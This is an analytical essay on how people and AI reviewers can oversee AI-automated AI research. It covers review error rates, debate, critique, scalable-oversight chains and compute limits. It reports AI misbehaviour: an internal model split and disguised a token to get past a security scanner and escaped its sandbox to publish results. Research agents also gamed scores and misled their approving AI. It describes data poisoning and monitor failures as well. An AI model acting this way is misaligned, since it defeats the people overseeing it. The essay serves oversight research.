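Suppose a share h of all proposed steps is harmful, and reviewers catch a share s of those. Each step then has a probability of h(1 − s) of being harmful and getting through. The chance that at least one harmful step gets through in n steps is

1 − (1 − h(1 − s))^n

If 1% of steps are harmful and reviewers catch 90% of them, the chance that they approve at least one harmful step over 1,000 steps is about 63%. If they catch only half, it is about 99%. They would have to catch about 99.5% to keep the chance below 5%.

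The formula assumes that missing one harmful step doesn't make reviewers more likely to miss the next. But reviewers probably have blind spots that make them miss similar faults repeatedly. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that their methods miss every harmful step and a 90% chance that they miss none. Reviewers still catch 90% of harmful steps on average, but the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps falls to about 10%. If their methods do fail, about ten harmful steps get through. The 63% also includes misses of minor harmful steps, so it is not the chance of a disaster.

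If a reviewer can't tell harmful steps from harmless ones, being stricter doesn't reduce the share of approved steps that are harmful. Suppose she refuses 30% of each kind. Out of 1,000 proposals, ten of them harmful, she approves 700, seven of them harmful, so the harmful share is still 1%. If the developer keeps proposing changes until it has 1,000 approvals, it ends up with ten harmful ones, the same number as without her, and her review has only slowed the process down. A reviewer who refused 90% of harmful steps and 10% of harmless ones would approve more of the original 1,000 proposals, 892 in total, and only one of those would be harmful.

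### Whether people can foresee the effects of training

It is hard to predict even whether a change will improve a model's score, which should be easier than predicting its side effects because researchers know which score to look at. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took 45 pairs of competing ideas from recent papers on language processing and asked experts which idea in each pair had worked better. The majority vote of five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, about as often as a coin toss. A language model trained for the study on earlier results was right for 29. The sample was small, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. A team that has worked on its own recipe for months may do better.

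Newer AI models can partly predict outcomes on small tasks. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing programs that compete in machine learning contests. When shown the code for each change, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five models, correctly predicted in 82% of cases whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results, and it consistently underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help researchers choose which experiments to run but can't replace running them.

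Side effects can be invisible in the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training examples that people and language models had screened to make sure they appeared unrelated to Ronald Reagan. They trained an existing open model, Qwen3-14B, further on 8,747 of these examples. When asked for its favourite leader, the model named Reagan in 9.4% of its answers before this training and 98.4% afterwards. Neither a keyword search nor a language model asked to judge the data had found anything. The experiment shows that a careful reader can approve data with a large hidden effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers built the data to have this effect.

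Fine-tuning a model on harmful or risky answers in one narrow field can also make it behave badly in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance or sports. On questions outside those fields, between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that such rates shift substantially with the choice of grader or threshold, and that nobody has settled why the effect spreads so widely. A reviewer might notice bad medical advice in a dataset but would have no obvious reason to expect it to change the model's answers on other subjects.

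Researchers can make some forecasts without training the model. Wang and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity as it read the data, then added that average to its activity while it answered test questions. With data that favoured pandas, this method predicted that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, and training produced 30%. For Reagan it predicted only 22%. With data meant to favour New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the rate fell to 3.4% after training. The researchers tried several strengths of the added signal and reported the best result, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

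Even a crude forecast could help an approver. A prediction that training on the data would more than double a model's mentions of Reagan is a good reason to hold the data back, even though the true effect was far larger. So people can learn something about a change before training. But someone has to think to ask about Reagan, and nobody can list every question worth asking about a frontier model.

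### What tests of a finished model miss

Tests after training measure the model's actual behaviour, but they often miss rare behaviour. As with random audits, a test of n answers has a 95% chance of detecting a misbehaviour only if it occurs in at least about 3/n of answers. OpenAI had its models write new replies for about 100,000 public conversations and used this formula to calculate that it could expect to detect misbehaviour at a rate of 0.003%. At that rate, a model that handled a million requests a day could misbehave 30 times a day.

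Larger samples help only if the tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, warns that ordinary tests may cover too few situations and often use deliberately difficult prompts. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

To test a new model in conditions closer to real use, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in conversations between users and an earlier model. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven for a standard set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but on average their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that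 nothing would change from the previous model. Their worst error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers made these forecasts using a finished model and real conversations, which someone approving a training run in advance doesn't have.

Tests also fall behind when models gain new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods and misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. When a security scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran. OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

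The argument against prior approval is therefore mostly right about approvals based only on a description of the change. But an approver can ask for more than a description, and she can limit what her approval permits.

### Small trial runs

Developers already try recipes on small models before a large run, and an approver could ask to see the results. But those results can be misleading. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 selections of training data using models with 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It compared this ranking with one from billion-parameter models whose settings were tuned for each selection. The rankings disagreed badly when the small models used a common learning rate. In one comparison, raising the learning rate slightly changed which of two datasets looked better.

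The researchers solved the problem simply by using a tiny learning rate for the small models. This raised the rank correlation between the two sizes above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. The result is good evidence that well-designed trials can guide decisions about performance. But the larger models were only eight times the size of the small ones, and the researchers ranked the data by how well the models predicted text, not by how safely they behaved.

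Side effects may appear only in large models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that tried to reproduce emergent misalignment in 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, with the effect concentrated at the largest sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites other studies that found the effect across many sizes, so it is unclear how well a trial on a small model would predict side effects in a large one. An approver would learn more from trials at several sizes. If a misbehaviour became more common with each increase in size, she could refuse the large run even if the rate was low in every trial.

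The developer can also divide a large run into stages and test a saved copy of the model after each one. The approver then permits only the next stage, and if a fault appears early, the developer can stop before using the rest of the computing power.

### Undoing a bad step

A missed change matters less if the developer can undo it. Suppose the developer finds and reverses a share r of the missed harmful steps before they do damage. The chance that at least one does damage is then

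1 − (1 − h(1 − s)(1 − r))^n

If r is 90%, the 63% in the earlier example falls to about 10%, and the 99% falls to about 39%. Reversal is especially valuable when reviewers are weak, because no one needs to have foreseen the fault.

OpenAI took this approach with its long-running model, first allowing limited internal use and monitoring it. When staff saw the failures that the tests had missed, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. OpenAI had failed to predict the model's behaviour when it gave the original approval, but it had allowed so little use that it could still correct the mistake.

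The same episode shows why a developer can't undo everything. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment, a faster way to train a small language model, only on the company's internal chat. The model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked method was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have recalled a dangerous one either.

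Undoing a step is also harder in AI research than in most software. A faulty model may have written code and training data for its successors before anyone finds the fault. If that takes three months and a new model enters research every month, the developer may have to withdraw three more models and check everything they produced. It also has to find the cause, or the next training run may repeat the fault. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives some hope of finding such causes, because it traces many surprising behaviours to unintended patterns in the training data. For example, models that had learned to contradict false statements also contradicted some true ones, and leaving out one dataset made them contradict users less often. But developers assemble training data from many sources, and the paper warns that nobody may check the combined dataset.

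### Refusing unless the evidence is good

An approver can also refuse every change by default and accept only those with strong evidence of safety. She will then let fewer harmful changes through, but she will also refuse many good ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose each change gets a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart. If the approver accepts a share δ of unsafe changes, she can accept at most this share of the safe ones:

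Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. In the example with 1,000 steps, reviewers had to catch 99.5% of harmful changes, so δ is 0.5%. The table applies the formula to three levels of skill.

| Δ | Chance of identifying the safe change in a pair with one safe and one unsafe | Share of safe changes she can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 6% |
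| 2 | 92% | 28% |
| 3 | 98% | 66% |

An approver who could identify the safe change in 76% of pairs would have to refuse 94% of good changes to meet this standard. A developer under competitive pressure probably wouldn't accept that for long.

The trade-off gets worse over more steps. Scrivens shows that if the share of unsafe changes accepted falls fast enough to keep the total risk bounded, the expected number of good changes accepted is usually bounded too, so improvement eventually stops. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Scrivens acknowledges that its central inequality is a standard result. The paper also assumes that the approver's ability to tell good changes from unsafe ones stays limited, but better tests could improve that ability.

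Scrivens proposes accepting only changes that someone has proved safe. For example, the approver could accept a change if a calculation showed that it was too small to move the system outside a region known to be safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, this rule accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that some estimated quantities were correct. But the method needs a mathematical definition of safe behaviour, and nobody has one for a property such as honesty. The rule in the example also accepts only small changes, and a training run meant to produce a much more capable model is a large one.

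A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes relaxing this rule by accepting statistical evidence instead of proof and dividing a fixed error budget among the steps. If a 5% budget were split equally over 1,000 steps, each decision could have at most a 0.005% chance of error. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement would then be at most 5%, even if the errors are related, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

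This is practical for a single score, because detecting the same improvement 80% of the time at the 0.005% level takes only about 3.6 times as much test data as at the 5% level. But the guarantee covers only the score the developer chose. A recipe could pass by making the model better at mathematics while also making it more deceptive, unless the developer had a good test for deception.

### Results that are easier to check than to produce

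People don't have to predict a result they can check afterward. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas had worked, but researchers could find out by running both. Where a bounded check exists, as for the faster program, checking also takes less effort than doing the work.

Experts can apparently still judge more open-ended work by AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering and wrote complete papers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

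The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They gave specific objections. For example, one reviewer pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The agents hadn't hidden anything from the reviewers to make their results look better. Another run on one of the questions, using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar weaknesses.

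This is evidence against the view that AI research is already beyond human judgement, though it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and better work may be harder to judge than work with obvious flaws.

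The reviewers read finished papers with results, while someone approving a training run has to decide before the main result exists. They judged whether the research was sound, not whether using it would make a model behave dangerously. They had also spent months working on the same questions themselves, and still needed days for each review. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will have that experience.

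## Using AI to help people review AI's changes

People can't read all the changes or foresee their effects, and the main answer to both problems is to have AI review the changes while a person decides whether to approve them. Enough copies of a model could read all 80,000 changes behind a training run overnight, test them and explain the important ones. A person would still formally approve every change, but how much she really decides would depend on what the AI does for her.

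### Informing, filtering and approving

An AI system informs the approver when it adds to what she can see, for example by pointing out a suspicious line or running an extra test. She can still look at the whole change and disagree. It filters when it chooses what she sees, for example by passing on only some of the changes or summarizing 140 experiments in two pages. It approves when a change goes ahead on the AI's verdict alone, as most commands now do in Claude Code.

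An AI filter can help reviewers catch many more harmful changes. In the example of 4,000 changes a day, 40 of them harmful, reviewers who read a random 500 catch about four of the harmful ones. If a filter chooses the 500 and includes 90% of the harmful changes, reviewers catch about 29. But nobody reads the other 3,500 changes, four of which are harmful, so the AI has in effect approved them, even though the company may call this human approval of every change.

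When a filter decides which changes reach people, human approval therefore covers only the changes they see. Even for those, the decision is no longer human if the approver relies only on the AI's recommendation. A developer can test for this by giving her some harmful changes with a recommendation to approve them. If she never refuses one, the AI is making the decisions.

### Critique

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people, usually helped by AI, to supervise systems that outperform them at the task. An early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) let people consult an unreliable chatbot while they answered difficult questions. They did substantially better than they did without it, and better than the chatbot did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

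One method is critique, in which an AI looks for faults in a piece of work and a person checks each one it reports. In the fictional audit of a program that ranks training settings, the team lead didn't know that the program gave unfinished runs the median score. An AI critic could have pointed to the line that does this. Instead of searching the whole program, he could then have confirmed that one claim in minutes by stopping a run on purpose.

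According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies showed that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, but that AI critics also report problems that don't exist. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code. In one review, the AI reported a fault that, if real, undermined the paper's core data. The scientist assessing that review thought a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find the fault.

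Checking such a claim can still take a lot of work. One of the scientists used Claude Code, another AI tool, to check a claim about code. Another thought a claim seemed correct but admitted they had not read all of the code. If specialists who set out to assess the reviews took such shortcuts, a busy approver probably would too.

Critique gives better grounds for refusing a change than for approving one. If the critic reports a serious fault and the approver confirms it, she can refuse the change without trusting the critic. But if the critic reports nothing, the change may be fine or the critic may have missed a fault, so she can approve it with confidence only if she has reason to think the critic rarely misses faults.

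### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, has two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Suppose the question is whether a new training recipe really reaches the old score with 8% less compute. One system argues that it does, and the other argues that the new training data contains copies of the test questions. The first replies that the agents removed all duplicates. The second then names three training problems that match test questions except for the variable names. The approver couldn't have searched the whole dataset, but she can compare three pairs of problems.

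The hope is that a false claim eventually depends on something a person can check, and that the opponent will find it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the systems instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In the example, the systems would go straight to the three pairs.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In five experiments, 507 people had to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half of these judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Reading the debate raised the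 judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Carro and colleagues also tested a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, true or false. The adviser didn't help the judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A manager who reads only a summary by the system that made the change is in a similar position, although that system is probably right more often than the adviser in the study. These results suggest that a developer should at least have a second system argue against each important change.

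These results don't show that debate makes an approver reliable, since 57.6% accuracy is only modestly better than a coin toss. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that would still be poor accuracy for approving a training run. The judges were also lay people judging factual questions, and nobody has shown that the gain carries over to experts judging AI research. The gain might be larger for those experts, because in earlier experiments debate worked best when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and agents usually know more about their code than the approver does.

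AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. Both models were still more accurate than the people, though the comparison is rough because the researchers had balanced the people's starting beliefs. The experiment is a reason to doubt that debate makes a weaker model a better judge, but it gives no reason to think people judge better than models.

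### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A developer might try to make AI review more reliable by adding a second AI reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses a share m of harmful changes and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The table shows the result when each reviewer misses 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Missed out of 40 harmful changes a day |
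|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 4 |

Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 because all reviewers reach the same verdict on half of the harmful changes and err independently on the rest. Ten reviewers together would still miss 5% of the harmful changes, only slightly fewer than two reviewers would.

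Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI systems to make correlated errors because they share training data, training methods and often the same weights. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates this with small experiments. Claude reviewed five short programs, each with one textbook bug, and found every bug in every run. When the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. All five reviews of one program raised the same side issue, missed the actual bug and declared the code correct, so repeating the review did not help. Detection rates for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the family, so a mixed panel would catch some bugs that a single model always misses. Each experiment used only five bugs, so the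 results show that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are.

A person can be a useful second reviewer even if she is much worse than the AI, provided she makes different mistakes. If the AI misses 10% of harmful changes and she independently misses 40%, they both miss 4%, which is fewer than two such AI reviewers would both miss if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

But she loses that advantage if she sees the AI's verdict first and adopts it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgment with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the AI got wrong. Showing them two contrasting judgments, as in a debate, seemed to reduce the problem.

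*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a filter that sent people the questions on which an AI had low confidence. The filter correctly picked out questions that needed human judgement, as the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122. One form of help, showing people the AI's own outputs, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. People who saw the AI's wrong answers often adopted them.

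An approver can avoid this by recording her own view before she sees the AI's, at least for important changes. A developer can also measure how strongly the reviewers' misses are correlated. Suppose it plants 200 faults and each reviewer misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, both reviewers will miss about two of the same faults, but if the correlation is 0.5, they will both miss about 11.

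### Whether AI review can replace human understanding

Bodkin and colleagues accept AI critiques as an aid to human reviewers but not as a replacement. They want people to keep overseeing AI's work until someone makes a strong safety case for ending that oversight. Clymer and colleagues similarly ask for a compelling reason before developers let AI assess safety evidence. Bodkin and colleagues also say they know of no documented case of a frontier developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. That is true of formal methods such as debate, but AI reviewers that comment on code are already common.

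Others hold that review by people alone is already impossible. roon took roughly this position when he wrote that OpenAI's staff had no real choice but to let one copy of Astra read another's work. If a company produces 4,000 changes a day, most of them will get an AI reviewer or no reviewer at all. An AI that misses 10% of harmful changes is far better than a person who never opens them. The company could instead produce fewer changes, but few developers will want to do that while their competitors don't.

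On this view, people should carefully check one model, use it to check a slightly more capable successor, and then use that successor to check the next. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how this might work. Many copies of one model, together with human researchers, study how to make its successor safe and estimate the probability that it isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, the successor is put to work and helps make the same estimate for the next model, with people doing less of the work each time.

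The two camps are closer than they sound. Clymer has also written about how developers might safely "pass the buck" to AI, and Bowkis and colleagues name that essay as one inspiration for their description. Most people in either camp would want evidence before trusting one model to check another, but the camps disagree about whether anyone can produce strong enough evidence in time.

Bodkin and colleagues cite two groups that would go further. Lu and others propose fully automating AI research, without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive pursues recursive self-improvement with automated reviews. Both groups acknowledge that safety remains an open problem.

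### How trust weakens from model to model

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They used the results to fit lines relating skill in each game to general ability, measured in Elo points, as in chess. A player with a 400-point advantage should win about 10 games out of 11.

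They then used these lines to estimate the chance of success when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of intermediate models.

| Game | What the overseeing side has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
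| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The success rates fall further as the gap in ability grows, but level off near 50% for debate.

Intermediate models help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for equally capable models. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of general ability adds a point of skill at overseeing or evading oversight, and the overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable model. If the first overseer checks the final model directly, it is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, the overseer is 400 points ahead at every step and succeeds 91% of the time at each, so all four steps succeed 68% of the time. Without the 600-point advantage, the direct check succeeds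 about 1% of the time and all four steps succeed only 0.3% of the time.

To decide whether a chain of checks is worth building, developers should test whether a model can reliably catch faults planted by another model of equal ability, because a chain of weak checks is worse than a single check.

The percentages are weak evidence about real reviews. Engels and colleagues used simplified games and older models, and AI played the overseers in every game. They also point out that many of the flaws in Backdoor Code would be obvious to a person. More capable models won that game more often mainly because more of their flaws worked, and the working flaws were no better hidden. The researchers also treated the steps as independent, but in a real chain a flawed model would help check its successor, so one failure could lead to others.

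### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence for passing trust from model to model is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the results.

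For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods largely kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

The agents' result is less impressive than the comparison with people suggests. The 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable. They see the agents' result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

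In one experiment close to the proposed chain, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full safety training. A weaker model can apparently do much of the work of training a stronger one to behave well on these measures. But the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), and the early version had already had some safety training, so the result provides little evidence about a successor far more capable than its overseer.

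AI also reviewed the agents' methods, because there were far more than people could inspect. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code and had to approve it before training, while another monitor checked that the agent's written description matched the code. A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 had rerun an unchanged model hoping for a lucky score, and eight had tried to mislead the AI that approved their code. None of them became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% covers only cheating that Claude recognised in Claude's own work. The unseen tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing anything.

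Such tests exist only for problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to aim at when a failure is new or very rare, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes the project in which agents nearly solved the problem of having a weak model supervise a stronger one. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. This was one early trial of one idea, but it shows why a developer should test an AI's discovery at full scale before relying on it.

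Someone also has to judge the evidence as a whole, which Bowkis and colleagues count among the particularly important tasks that people do unreliably. Suppose a model writes ten papers, each concluding that its successor is safe, and each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped invent debate, argue that neither debate nor similar methods can yet combine uncertain findings that share assumptions.

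People are also bad at this, so giving a person the final judgement doesn't solve the problem. She can at least ask what assumption the ten papers share, and have people or a differently trained model challenge it before she approves the successor. If she approves the successor and the assumption is wrong, the successor will help write the next ten papers.

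## Limiting compute and the age of models used for research

If neither people nor AI reviewers can judge a successor in time, a government or developer can slow the arrival of successors. A compute limit caps the computing power that may go into training or AI research, in total or as a share of what a company has. Under a lag rule, a developer must wait a set number of months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Auditors can enforce many such limits without understanding each change, because they mainly have to count chips, operations or months.

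Slower progress can give reviewers time to do their job, though it doesn't make any one change safer. In the earlier example, a developer made 4,000 changes a day and its reviewers could carefully read 500. If the number of changes fell in proportion to the compute available for research, a tenfold cut would leave 400 a day, and the reviewers could read them all. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because the developer would drop the experiments that use the most compute before it cut back on writing code. The extra time would also be lost if the developer responded by cutting its reviewers.

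### A pause or a fixed share of compute

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The following month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out several possible limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group worked them out in about a week and called them tentative. The table describes three of them.

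| Limit | What auditors check | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: all compute serves outside customers | Whether any chips do other work | New training, and safety research that needs compute |
| Fixed shares: at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How much compute goes to each use, and whether the safety research is public | Most capability research, and secrecy about safety research |
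| Lag rule: about nine months | Which models take part in AI research, and when they finished training | The newest models' help with research |

During a pause, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, but any chips not serving paying customers would have to sit idle. Auditing would be fairly easy because any frontier training would be a violation. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a pause with little preparation, but sees it as a stopgap. Staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile training data for later. An exception for safety research would be desirable, but someone would have to decide what qualifies.

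The fixed shares could last longer. They leave at most 5% of a company's compute for making models more capable, or 5,000 chips out of 100,000. Outside auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check that the compute reported as serving customers was used for that. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

The safety share is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a team that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate the two, so it would instead require companies to publish the code and results from this share, with limited exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used the share to improve its models' capabilities would pay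 for all the compute, and its competitors would benefit from the results.

Publication reduces the incentive to cheat but may make the research less useful. The most relevant safety experiments often involve a company's newest training methods, which it won't want to publish, so researchers may use older or simpler systems instead. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. Auditors could allow more secrecy case by case, and the government would raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked. The group's modelling assumes that this 25% would still advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would. On that assumption, the effective limit on capability research is 10% of compute, rather than the 5% the rule appears to allow.

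### Whether progress can speed up on fixed compute

Limiting compute may not keep progress slow, because better software lets a company do more research with the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI did all AI research with a fixed amount of hardware.

Its simplest model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months to write the next 18. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find, so the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles.

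If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually end this, but nobody knows how far away they are. Progress accelerates only when each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

Forethought expresses the same condition with r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. An analysis of image recognition put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed compute. The table shows what that lower range implies if the first doubling takes one month.

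| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 8-fold improvement after 7 months, 16-fold after 15 |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold improvement after 12 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Unlimited improvement within 3.4 months |

The estimate therefore doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. But even the bottom of the range implies an eightfold improvement in seven months, at a time when AI would already be doing all the research.

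Forethought raises two objections to its own argument. The first is that past software improvements came while compute was growing quickly, so they may be due largely to researchers running more experiments. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. However, the trials with training data showed that small runs can mislead. The second objection is that each new model takes months to train. Forethought answers that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

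Critics quoted by Transformer doubt that there is enough data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills people learn through experience, such as running huge computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge isn't written down. He thinks collecting it would take months or years, even for very capable AI. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to learn efficiently from small amounts of real-world data, and companies to find a way round the shortage. If Reed is right, reviewers will get some extra time even without a rule. But a government can't count on this, because a new training method could remove the shortage without much warning.

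### Why a fixed share gains its time too early

In the accelerating version of Forethought's model, a compute limit slows progress most during the early doublings of software efficiency. With a tenth of the compute, every doubling takes ten times as long, so the whole process takes 80 months instead of eight. The first doubling takes 20 months instead of two, and the tenth takes about six and a half weeks instead of four and a half days. Of the 72 months gained, 49 come during the first four doublings, when the software is still at most 16 times as efficient as at the start.

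The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own proposal. A constant share gains most of its time while capability is relatively low, but the time would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. If reviewers need a month to examine a new generation, 20 months is far more than they need at the start, and they may have too little time later.

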